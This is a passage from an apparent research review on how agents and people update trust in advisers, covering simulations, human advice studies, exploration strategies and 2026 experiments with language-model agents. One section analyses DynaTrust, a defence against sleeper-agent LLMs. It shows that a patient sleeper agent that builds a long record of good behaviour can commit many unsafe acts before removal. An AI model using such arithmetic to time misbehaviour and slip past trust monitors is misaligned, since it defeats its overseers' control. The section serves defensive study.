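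If the population had two opposite profiles, as in the main simulations, these runs also left out the biggest drawback of a high γ, which is that good advisers can lose trust through bad luck. Like-minded experts in such a population never give a bad tip of their own, so this doesn't happen once the trust network has settled. Real advisers make mistakes, so the simulations provide little evidence about how well a high γ would work for them.

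### When a failure should count for more

Losses from failures may be larger than gains from successes. If Ada gains one unit from a good tip and loses four from a bad one, she breaks even with an adviser who is right 80% of the time. With γ = 0.8, neutral trust corresponds to exactly that accuracy. In general, if a bad result loses L times as much as a good one gains, setting γ to L/(1 + L) makes neutral trust the break-even point.

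But this builds the stakes into the score, so T no longer estimates how often the adviser is right. A single γ also can't suit both a trial order of fifty boxes and a year's supply, and Ada may report her score for Cleo to someone who has far less to lose. It seems better to keep an undistorted record and weigh the stakes in each decision.

A better argument for asymmetry is that failures can be more informative than successes. Suppose every adviser is either reliable and right 95% of the time, or a guesser who is right half the time. A good tip is 1.9 times as likely to come from a reliable adviser as from a guesser, while a bad tip is ten times as likely to come from a guesser. One failure therefore cancels out between three and four successes, so Ada should lose trust faster than she gains it. The right asymmetry depends on the kinds of adviser she expects to meet, however. If they were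 all either guessers or saboteurs, with saboteurs right only 5% of the time, successes would be more informative and she should gain trust faster than she loses it.

Some agents also earn trust in order to abuse it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed a defence for teams of language-model agents that may include a sleeper agent, which behaves well until a particular trigger sets it off. When one agent sends another an instruction, a small model screens it and refers doubtful cases to a jury of other agents. The verdict then updates the sender's score:

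T = G / (G + B)

Each safe act adds 1 to G and each unsafe act adds Ψ to B, where Ψ is a penalty factor well above 1. Both amounts are larger for critical tasks. The system replaces any agent whose T falls below about 0.3 with a fresh copy that doesn't have the old agent's memory.

In the long run, this rule has the same effect as the 2008 rule. Counting each failure Ψ times divides the agent's odds by Ψ, so a Ψ of 4 corresponds to a γ of 0.8. But the 2008 rule gives old results less weight over time, while this one keeps them at full weight.

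This rule is weak against a patient attacker, because the longer a sleeper agent behaves well, the more unsafe acts it can commit before it loses trust. Suppose Ψ is 10 and an agent starts with G at 1 and B at 0. After 20 safe acts, one unsafe act lowers T from 1 to 0.68, and five lower it below 0.3. After 100 safe acts, one unsafe act lowers T only to 0.91, and it takes 24 to lower it below 0.3. Li and colleagues write that a single malicious act can make trust collapse, but this is true only if Ψ is large compared with the agent's record.

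In a run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, one sleeper agent's trust score dropped at attacks such as those in turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered in between. It fell below the threshold only in turn 69, when it reached 0.226. Auditing continued throughout, so the earlier attacks may have failed even though removal was slow.

In the main tests, Li and colleagues combined programming tasks with malicious triggers at a ratio of five to one. They used four multi-agent frameworks, each with five language models. They also tested a rule that isolates an agent as soon as it fails one check.

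| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | not given | 85.4% |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

Isolation after one failed check is like the 2008 rule with γ set to 1, where a single failure reduces T to 0 and later successes cannot raise it. Isolation blocked slightly more attacks than DynaTrust, but far fewer tasks got done.

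Li and colleagues also tested DynaTrust without its changing trust scores. Across the 20 combinations of framework and model, the average share of attacks blocked fell from about 92% to 80%, and false alarms rose from about 2% to 7%. This supports keeping a record of past behaviour, but it is weaker evidence on whether asymmetry helps, because they tested no version in which safe and unsafe acts counted equally.

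### Bad luck and retaliation

A heavy penalty only works if the judges are accurate. If the auditors in a system like DynaTrust wrongly condemn one harmless act in ten, the long-run formula gives an honest agent's trust as drifting towards 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1Ψ), which is below 0.3 for any Ψ above 21. The system would eventually remove every honest agent. Ada would also lose good advisers in the 2008 model if she drops anyone whose trust falls below 0.3. At γ = 0.8 one unlucky tip is enough, and once she stops asking an adviser, she can't find out that she was wrong.

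Mistakes do more damage when both sides react to them. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in four repeated games of up to 500 rounds, varying how many past rounds the agents could see. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B agents cooperated 92.1% of the time when they could see two past rounds and only 20.6% when they could see 80.

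According to Liu and colleagues, one stray act provokes retaliation, and the record of that retaliation stays visible and provokes more. When they replaced the visible history with an invented, cooperative one of the same length, the agents largely went back to cooperating. This suggests that the problem came from the content of the history, not just its length.

However, based on the agents' written reasoning, Liu and colleagues link the decline mainly to agents thinking less about future rounds, rather than to growing suspicion. The games also test cooperation, not advice. But they illustrate a risk the 2008 model leaves out, that an adviser who unfairly loses Ada's trust may respond by giving her worse advice.

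### Do people lose trust faster than they gain it?

Designers often defend asymmetric rules by saying that human trust works this way. They commonly cite *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), which argues that distrust is central to public conflicts over risk and that technological and social changes systematically destroy trust. In Slovic's research on nuclear energy, bad events affected people's reported trust much more than good ones did, a pattern Slovic called the asymmetry principle.

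Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, questioned the explanation. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found the same overall pattern. But British opinion was mostly against such food, and opponents might take bad news more seriously because it confirmed what they already thought. People with clear views for or against did mostly interpret events to fit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news. Some asymmetry therefore seems real, but averaging over a mostly opposed public exaggerates it. The two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, also found evidence that both the kind of news and people's initial trust mattered.

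Trust doesn't always recover slowly. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* uses European opinion surveys from 1996, 1999 and 2002, years when the British press reported a series of alarming events about biotechnology. British trust in biotechnology risk managers fell between the first two surveys, as expected, but rebounded sharply by the third. Surveys three years apart can't show how quickly trust changed, but the rebound is evidence against lasting damage.

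These studies measured trust in institutions, mostly by asking people about it. Experiments on advice are closer to Ada's situation. Researchers typically ask participants for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. The weight of advice is how far a participant moves toward the adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between the two original estimates. If Ada first guesses that she needs 100 boxes, hears 200 from an adviser and settles on 130, the weight is 0.3, which is about the average in such studies according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024).

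Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people give to advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. Participants gave their own opinions more weight than the adviser's. They formed a view of an adviser quickly and revised it asymmetrically, which suggests that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports a general-knowledge task in which participants were randomly assigned a good or a poor adviser. The average weight was 0.52 for good advisers and 0.26 for poor ones, so people clearly learned from results. The asymmetry need not be a bias, since failures are more informative than successes if most advisers are good.

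*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, a later paper, is less convincing evidence of asymmetry. It found average weights of 48% for advisers whom participants believed to be good, 37% for those described neutrally and 32% for those believed to be poor. The paper interprets this as people treating an unknown adviser much like a bad one, because the risk of bad advice looms larger than the chance of good advice. But the results can also support the opposite conclusion, since a good description raised the weight by 11 percentage points compared with a neutral one, while a bad description lowered it by only 5.

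People also respond to the order of events differently from the 2008 rule, which gives recent results the most weight. At γ = 0.8, a newcomer who gives a good tip and then a bad one ends at 0.12, while one who gives the same tips in reverse order ends at 0.28. But in an experiment on online financial advice, *First Impressions Matter* found that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad than those who gave bad advice first. The early good record apparently reduced the effect of the later failure. A count of good and bad results, like the one in DynaTrust, ends at the same value in either order, so it doesn't reproduce this behaviour either.

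### Language-model agents that pay to check

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested whether language-model agents lose trust faster than they gain it. Chen made checking expensive and counted how often agents did it, rather than asking them how much they trusted one another.

Four agents, A to D, are locked in a room and need a four-part password. Each agent can see one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each survivor's score is the number of coins it has left.

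One language model plays A, B and C, while D follows a script that determines when its answer is wrong. The others have to infer D's errors, either when another agent endorses a different answer to D's puzzle or when a volunteer dies.

Models differ in how cautious they are to begin with, so Chen compared each one with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The agents with memory carried a running summary from game to game. Chen tested six models, running each five times with a reliable D and ten times with each pattern of failures. These are small samples, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

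| Model | Without memory | With memory, D always right | With memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut it by about 40%, though Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. These drops reflect trust in the whole team, not only in D, because the other teammates were usually reliable too. An Opus agent explained its decision by citing a "perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

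Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. Models began checking a partner with a clean record less within a few games. When a partner failed in the first game, they reduced their checking only gradually over the ten reliable games that followed. The effect varied a lot between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it did without memory, while Sonnet checked as much on average as if the partner had never failed.

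The models also differed in whom they checked. After D's single failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. The two Claude models kept dividing their checks about equally among the four puzzles. In trust-network terms, GPT-5.1 and Gemini lowered their score for D, while the Claude models became warier of every agent.

Two failures in a row changed this. The next table shows results for the two Claude models under different failure patterns, excluding games in which D was wrong.

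| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |

Chen found that failures close together cause more lasting suspicion than the same number spread apart. Both models singled out D much more after failures in games 1 and 2 than after failures in games 1 and 5. They did about the same amount of checking in both cases, so the timing affected where they looked.

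The 2008 rule gives the opposite result. If A, B and C noticed every failure and used γ = 0.8, their average trust in D over the nine games in the table would be 0.53 with failures in games 1 and 2, and 0.39 with failures in games 1 and 5. Chen suggests that the models remember a partner's record as a short story, in which two failures add up to "D is unreliable" only if they come in a row.

This result calls for some caution because, in the pattern with failures in games 1 and 5, three of the nine games in the average came before the second failure, which makes suspicion look weaker. Also, for Opus, adjacent failures in games 4 and 5 led to a smaller share of checks on D than the spread-out failures did, though here too three games came before any failure.

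The effect of an early good record varied by model. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if the two failures had come after three reliable games, and 55% if they had come at the start. This matches the human preference for advisers who start well. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, responding more strongly to a broken good record than to a bad start. GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D after the later failures and 82% after the early ones, while Gemini aimed 43% and 21%.

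Agents that checked less generally scored higher. GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every pattern of failures, from 3.80 coins out of a possible 4 with a reliable D to 2.60 after three early failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17. When D sometimes failed, 99% of deaths among Flash agents happened because nobody volunteered, and 1% because of a wrong password. The ranking of the other models depended on D's behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 with a reliable D but 1.92 after two early failures, while Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

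Chen infers that demanding as much checking as possible doesn't make a team safe. That is true in this game, where every check costs a coin and every round of hesitation can kill someone. It is less clear that Flash did badly because it didn't trust its teammates, since a model reluctant to commit to an answer would also check more and volunteer less. The cautious models might well have outperformed the others if a wrong password had killed the whole team rather than only the volunteer.

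## Whom agents consult, and how trust limits what they learn

In the 2008 model, Ada may receive a dozen recommendations for one purchase, but she follows only one and updates only one trust score. Since she mostly follows advisers she trusts, she collects plenty of evidence about them and very little about the others. She therefore soon lowers her trust in someone she overrates, after some disappointing purchases, but she may never discover that she trusts someone else too little.

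### The cost of one bad tip

Suppose Ben and Cleo are equally good advisers and Ada trusts both at 0.9, so she follows each half the time. Then Cleo gives one bad tip. The table shows the effect under the 2008 update rule, first with equal gains and losses (γ = 0.5) and then with fast losses (γ = 0.8).

| γ | Trust in Cleo after the bad tip | Cleo's share of Ada's choices at β = 1 | Cleo's share at β = 2 | Good tips needed to return to 0.9 |
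|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 23% | 8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 14% | 2.4% | 10 |

At γ = 0.8, Cleo needs ten good tips in a row to recover, but a tip counts only if Ada follows it. If Ben's score stayed at 0.9 and Cleo made no more mistakes, recovery would take about 35 purchases on average at β = 1 and about 99 at β = 2. But Ben's score rises with each good tip, which shrinks Cleo's share further. If Ben never fails, the chance that Ada never follows Cleo again is 25% at β = 1 and 89% at β = 2.

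Ben will probably make a mistake at some point, and then Cleo gets another chance. Ada's purchases don't suffer in the meantime if the two are equally good, but they do if Cleo is the better adviser. Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and an agent tries each once and then always follows whoever has the better average so far. With probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the better adviser is wrong the first time and the worse one is right. The better adviser's average is then 0, and the other's always stays above 0, so the agent never returns to the better adviser. At least 12% of such agents therefore make, on average, one fewer good purchase in every five.

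Ada's mistake also affects everyone who hears Cleo's tips through her.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner repeats what has worked, so it keeps testing the options it overrates and stops testing the ones it underrates. They show that such ordinary learning can produce the aversion to risk and change that people and organisations often seem to have, and that observers tend to put down to character or culture.

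The result is a bias against risky options and new ones. Ada becomes biased against advisers whose tips vary a lot in quality, because they are more likely to start with a bad one, and against newcomers, because they have no earlier successes to offset a failure. Denrell and March find that the bias shrinks when the learner learns more slowly or less precisely, or remembers its experiences less reliably. But such a learner is also more likely to stay with a bad option.

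*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even when a learner samples a distrusted option less often instead of dropping it completely. Suppose an adviser's tips are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An agent tries two of them, then tries ten more if their average is positive and one more otherwise. The expected value of its final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of such agents end with a negative average.

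Bad first impressions last longer than good ones, even though the agent only takes averages. If the first two tips average +1, ten further tips lower the average to about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the agent gets only one further tip, which raises the average to only about −0.67.

Denrell proves the same for learners who start with an accurate belief and give recent results more weight, as the 2008 rule does at γ = 0.5. Equal gains and losses therefore don't remove the bias. The settled scores in the discussion of asymmetric updating assumed that Ada kept consulting an adviser however little she trusted them. If she stops consulting advisers she distrusts, her scores will tend to be even lower. Even ideal statistical reasoners avoid the bias only partly. In one standard case, where both the payoffs and the reasoners' initial expectations follow a normal distribution, their estimates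 are right on average, but most of them underestimate the option and a minority overestimate it by a larger amount.

Shared scores can have the same problem. Denrell points out that if customers avoid products with poor reviews, those products get few new reviews, so a bad rating lasts longer than a good one. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this the collective hot stove effect when it affects a group's shared valuations. An unlucky adviser is probably better off with private scores, because agents who haven't had a bad tip from it will keep asking it for advice.

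Learning from other people can also help. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier combined computer models with an online study and found that it improved people's decisions even when most of them were too averse to risk. In the 2008 model, though, Cleo would gain little from this, because if Ben passes on one of Cleo's tips and Ada likes the result, Ada raises her score for Ben.

### Giving advisers another chance

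The simplest remedy is to consult someone at random occasionally. If Ada chooses between Ben and Cleo at random for 10% of her purchases, she consults Cleo on at least 5% of them, whatever Cleo's score. EigenTrust reserves a 10% chance of selection for sources without a reputation, for much the same reason. But random choice is as likely to pick an adviser who has failed fifty times as one who has failed once. If half of Ada's neighbours have tastes opposite to hers, this policy leads to about one bad purchase in twenty for as long as she follows it.

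A more selective method adds a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version, called upper confidence bound or UCB, an agent gives each adviser the score

average result + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the agent's total number of purchases and n is how often it has followed that adviser. It then follows the adviser with the highest score. Suppose Ada has made 100 purchases, 90 on Ben's advice with an 80% success rate and 10 on Cleo's with a 60% success rate. Ben scores 0.80 + 0.32 = 1.12 and Cleo scores 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56, so Ada follows Cleo. If Cleo's success rate stays at 60%, Ada returns to Ben after 25 more of Cleo's tips, having given up about five good purchases to make sure. UCB is meant for long relationships, in which this cost is small compared with the cost of ignoring a better adviser for years. It also needs a count of past tips, which a single trust score doesn't contain.

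Ada could also forget gradually, letting the scores of advisers she isn't using drift back towards neutral. If the gap between Cleo's score and 0.5 shrinks by 5% with every purchase, Cleo rises from 0.18 to 0.34 after 14 purchases without giving any good tips. This makes sense if advisers change, for example because a firm has replaced its buyer. If they don't change, forgetting discards useful evidence. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) presents a memory of this kind for teams of language-model agents, in which old evidence about each peer fades at every step. By the paper's formula, when a peer's ability is constant, the signal stands out from the noise about three times as clearly if the memory keeps 99% of old evidence at each step as it does at 90%.

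The same system also avoids the hot stove effect more directly, because after each question it receives feedback on whether each peer was right, including those whose answers it didn't use. In one test where the reliable peer changed, the memory raised a small model's rate of correct choices from 46% to 71%.

Ada can do something similar for matters of fact. If Ben says a box will keep out grease and Cleo says it won't, one purchase tests them both. For matters of taste, she learns only about the boxes she buys, though she could give credit to everyone who recommended them. She could also pay to check a distrusted adviser's tip without acting on it, as the agents in Chen's password game did with their teammates' puzzles.

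### Replacing contacts

Agents can also drop the neighbours they distrust. Walter and colleagues tried this in an extension of the 2008 model with 40 agents, two opposite profiles and 80 links. At intervals, each agent picked one of its links at random. It kept the link with probability T and otherwise replaced it with a link to another agent chosen at random.

At β = 0, agents ignored trust when choosing recommendations. They made poor purchases at first, but because they tested all their neighbours, their trust scores became accurate. They then dropped neighbours with the opposite profile, and the network split into two separate clusters. After that, even randomly chosen recommendations were good, because they all came from like-minded agents.

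At β = 1, agents made better purchases early on but rarely tested neighbours they didn't already trust. Clusters formed here too, but links between them remained. This is probably because, if new links start at 0.5, an unused link has an even chance of surviving each review, whichever profile it leads to. Agents therefore keep some contacts they know nothing about.

Walter and colleagues show only one sample network and give no performance figures, so we can't tell from the simulation how much exploration is best. But it suggests that rewiring could make the hot stove effect worse. If Ada reviews her link to Cleo when her trust in Cleo is 0.18, she drops the link with probability 0.82. In a network of 40 agents, a random new link has only about a 1 in 39 chance of reconnecting her to Cleo.

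### Do language-model agents explore?

An agent benefits from advice only if it judges its peers correctly, chooses the right one to consult and uses the answer well. Researchers tested language-model agents on all three in 2026, and the agents often managed one without the others.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent chooses which peer to consult. They had an agent delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had used each peer and how well that had gone. They ran the experiment 30 times with each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

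All three models tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, sending nearly every question to A in some runs and to B in others. UCB, which the researchers ran for comparison, mostly favoured A. The choice made little difference, since always choosing B gives, on average, only five fewer right answers out of 50. The two peers are also hard to tell apart. Even after 25 questions to each, A would look better only about three times in four, and the agents settled on a peer with far less evidence than that.

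In larger tests with several agents, Choi and colleagues told models to balance trying new peers against using proven ones, but the models often did worse than random choice. Their method, MACE, uses a small learning program instead of the language model to choose peers. The program predicts how useful each peer will be, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the peer with the highest total. Its predictions use features such as the peer's past success and how much the peer's answer differs from the agent's own.

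Chu and colleagues repeated this comparison in a preliminary test for their peer-memory experiment and got mixed results. When the language models chose whom to read, each Gemma-4-31B agent consulted the same peer almost every time, and Qwen3-32B agents also varied their choices far less than random selection would. Qwen's final answers scored 25.2 on a 100-point scale, compared with 27.3 under random selection. Gemma's scored 13.1, compared with 12.7, so relying on one peer did no visible harm there.

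Newer models vary widely. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model makes three successive decisions about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. The scenarios state all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. In 15 scenarios, the best first move costs slightly more than the alternative but reveals more about the partner.

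For example, a model planning a shipment can reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on just one of them. Reserving both has a lower expected cost in the first round (1.837 against 1.860), but the model learns only whether at least one route worked, not which adviser was right. Over all three rounds, reserving both costs more, at 9.282 against 8.681 for relying on one adviser first.

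| Model | All three decisions optimal, 324 scenarios | Chose the more informative first move, 15 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 |

Sonnet did badly at learning from ordinary work, but it readily bought tests. It bought one in 29 of 32 other scenarios where the best choice was not to test the partner. Chu and Huang also compared seven pairs of matched scenarios. In one version of each pair, Sonnet could learn about its partner by dividing the work in an informative way, and it never did. In the other, it could buy an explicit audit, and it correctly did so every time. Sonnet apparently takes into account what an action would reveal only when the action is labeled as a test.

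Fifteen scenarios is a small sample, but a spread from 0 to 15 is too wide to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that real advisers don't come with stated probabilities. Sol's near-perfect score shows that a model can plan its learning when it knows the rules, but it would be harder if the model had to work out the rules too.

### Remembering which peers were useful

An agent that will work with the same peers again can save what it learns about them and explore less next time. Chu and colleagues tested whether this helps on the six-agent group described at the start, in which only two agents hold evidence. MACE chose whom each agent consulted in each of the three rounds.

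The agents first answered 40 questions, with the same two agents holding the evidence each time. For the next 40, the researchers compared agents that kept their records of one another with agents that started afresh. They ran this comparison 12 times for each of two models, varying which agents held the evidence. The table shows the effect of saved memory, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Regret" measures how far the peers the agents chose fell short of those that turned out best on average, and the final score measures how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

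| Effect of saved memory | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices going to another agent with evidence, in percentage points | +4.88 (+0.77 to +9.00) | +4.09 (+1.80 to +6.37) |
| Regret, relative to a fresh start | −7.4% (−12.8% to −2.1%) | −6.0% (−11.5% to −0.5%) |
| Final score, in points out of 100 | −1.26 (−3.15 to +0.62) | +0.23 (−0.57 to +1.04) |

Saved memory clearly helped agents choose better peers, but it did not detectably improve accuracy. For Gemma, the advantage in choosing evidence holders fell from 9.6 points in the first half to 2.2 in the second as the fresh agents caught up. For Qwen, it stayed at around 4 to 5 points.

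The experiment may have been too small to detect a gain. A Qwen agent's score improved by roughly 5 or 6 points more when it read an answer from a peer with evidence than from a peer without. Saved memory redirected about 5% of choices. This report estimates that this should raise the average score by about 0.3 points per round, or less than one point over three rounds. The interval for Qwen extends nearly two points on either side of the estimate, so the results are compatible with a small gain or a small loss.

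The records of individual consultations also show why choosing better peers helps so little. Agents exchange only short answers, typically three or four words, so the agent reading one can't see what it is based on. The peer's answer was better than the reading agent's own in 18.7% of Qwen's consultations with a fresh start and 20.9% with saved memory. Agents also gave up good answers. One agent with evidence correctly answered that a company was based in Mumbai, then changed its answer to "Unknown" after reading that answer from a peer without evidence. Qwen agents that had a perfect answer replaced it with a worse one in 10.5% of consultations with a fresh start and 11.6% with saved memory.

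Chu and colleagues then tested what happens when saved memory goes out of date. Using a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, they moved the evidence to two agents that hadn't had it before. Saved memory lowered the final score by 1.50 points (interval −2.79 to −0.20) when the evidence moved, and by 0.11 points when it stayed where it was. The study's main measure was the difference between these two effects, −1.38 points (interval −3.50 to +0.73), which could be due to chance.

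Agents with outdated memories chose to reread their own previous answer 5 percentage points more often than fresh agents did (interval 3.2 to 6.8), but they didn't consult the peers that used to have the evidence noticeably more often. It isn't clear why they reread their own answers more, but an agent that consults itself learns nothing about who holds the evidence now.

### Judging a peer by its record

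In that experiment, MACE judged the peers for the agents. Language models that have to judge peers themselves may ignore past performance. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models a question, two peers' current answers and a record of five earlier rounds in which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. After training with rewards for correct final answers, Qwen2.5-3B answered 86.5% of a set of maths problems correctly when it could read the peers' reasoning.

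To test whether the model was using the record, the researchers swapped the peers' roles at the last moment, so that the reliable peer gave the wrong answer. Accuracy should have dropped sharply if the model relied on the record, but it fell only to 81.1%, so the model was mostly evaluating the answers themselves. It also depended heavily on those answers. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7%, compared with 64.9% for a version trained to work alone.

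Zhou and colleagues address this by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the peers' history and writes an assessment of them, including who is most reliable. In the second, it sees the new question, the peers' answers and its assessment, but not the history. This keeps a persuasive current answer from affecting how the model assesses the peer who gave it. With separate rewards for naming the right peer and giving the right answer, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 86.5% to 100%.

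In a version of the test where peers gave only their answers, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% when the researchers added the reward for naming the reliable peer without splitting the task. Without the split, the model had learned to guess from the current answers which peer was reliable.

Larger models benefited too, without any extra training, when they faced one honest peer and three deceptive ones. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 90% to 100% on a set of 40 difficult science questions, a difference of only four questions. With ordinary peers of varying ability, it did slightly worse in one test, probably because the best peer, Gemini 3 Flash, had little knowledge that Gemini 3 Pro lacked.

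Trusting a peer's good record also leaves an agent vulnerable if that peer later fails or turns malicious, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. When they swapped the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 40 percentage points under the two-stage method. Their setup avoids the hot stove effect because the history covers every peer in every round. An agent that built this record from its own consultations would know much less about the peers it had avoided.

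### Acting on trust

Knowing how reliable a partner is doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang gave models the exact probability that a partner was reliable instead of having them estimate it. Claude Haiku then avoided six of its eight earlier mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna avoided four of six but made three new ones.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in negotiations. Five language-model agents represent parties such as a company, a ministry and a local community, and must agree on the terms of a project. One of them secretly wants the talks to fail. A deal needs four of the five votes, and every game has at least one deal that all four honest parties could accept. The same parties play 20 games in a row. After each game they update their trust scores for one another, and they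 carry over only these scores to the next game.

The researchers concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because some of the other models nearly always reached agreement. By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and scoring method. But having the scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. The scores made a difference only when agents also received explicit advice on how to use them in proposals and votes.

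The next table gives Grok's agreement rates in a second setting, with one hard bargainer and three honest parties who are more flexible. In the third column, agents received the advice together with trust scores that other agents had formed without it.

| How agents formed trust | Scores, no advice | Same scores, with advice | Advice from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula applied to counts of good and bad behaviour | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
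| A fixed list of criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Without trust scores, the rate was 45.5%. Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust-agreement gap" for the value that agents leave unused. Based on the first two columns, this gap is at least 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, because even better advice might exist. The scores were the same in both columns, so the improvement came entirely from how agents used them.

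The advice may have helped a little by itself. With random trust scores and the same advice, Grok reached agreement 55.5% of the time, 10 points more than with no scores, though this could be chance. With scores based on the model's own criteria, the rate was another 13 points higher, a statistically significant difference. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers, the gap was only 3.5 to 8 points and could have been zero. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but benefited less from the scores, and the advice made no significant difference to it in either setting.

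The agents' written reasoning suggests one way accurate distrust can backfire. Some honest parties expected the saboteur to reject a deal, assumed the deal would fail, and voted against it themselves. But a deal needed only four votes, so the honest parties could have passed it without the saboteur.

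## Trusting similar agents when preferences differ

Most of the experiments with language-model agents used questions with a right answer, so a peer who gave good advice to one agent gave good advice to all. When the question is a matter of taste, Ada needs advisers who like what she likes. How well she does depends on how much tastes vary across the population and whether she can tell who shares hers.

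Walter and colleagues measure the similarity of two profiles, ω, by comparing the two agents' ratings of every option:

ω = average of (1 − |first agent's rating − second agent's rating|)

Because ratings are either +1 or −1, ω is the share of options two agents agree on minus the share they disagree on. Two agents who agree on 80 out of 100 options, for example, have an ω of 0.6. If each agent likes exactly half of the options, ω also equals the correlation between their ratings, so researchers can compare the model with data on people's tastes.

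The case for trusting similar agents goes like this:

1. Ada and Ben have agreed on most of the options they have both tried.
2. Their tastes are stable, and future options will resemble past ones.
3. So they will probably agree on most future options.
4. Ben recommends only things he likes.
5. So Ada will probably like what Ben recommends.

Battiston and colleagues show that if Ada and Ben each like half of the options and Ada tries everything Ben likes, her average rating equals ω. If ω is 0.6, she likes 80% of his recommendations.

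The second premise fails gradually as tastes change. Suppose Ada and Ben once agreed about everything, and each has since changed their mind about a tenth of the options, independently of the other. Each person's changes multiply ω by 0.8, as an extra person in a chain of advice would, so ω is now 0.64. The first premise requires enough shared experience to show that their agreement is more than luck. The argument also doesn't help Ada if she can't reach anyone similar.

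### What a similar adviser is worth

Walter and colleagues give a formula for expected performance once trust has settled:

Φ = Σ ω w(ω) ν(ω) / Σ w(ω) ν(ω), where w(ω) = ((1 + ω) / (1 − ω))^(β/2)

Here ν(ω) is the frequency of similarity ω between askers and advisers, and w(ω) is the weight from the choice rule, with similarity in place of centred trust. Φ is therefore an average of ω in which similar advisers get more weight as β rises.

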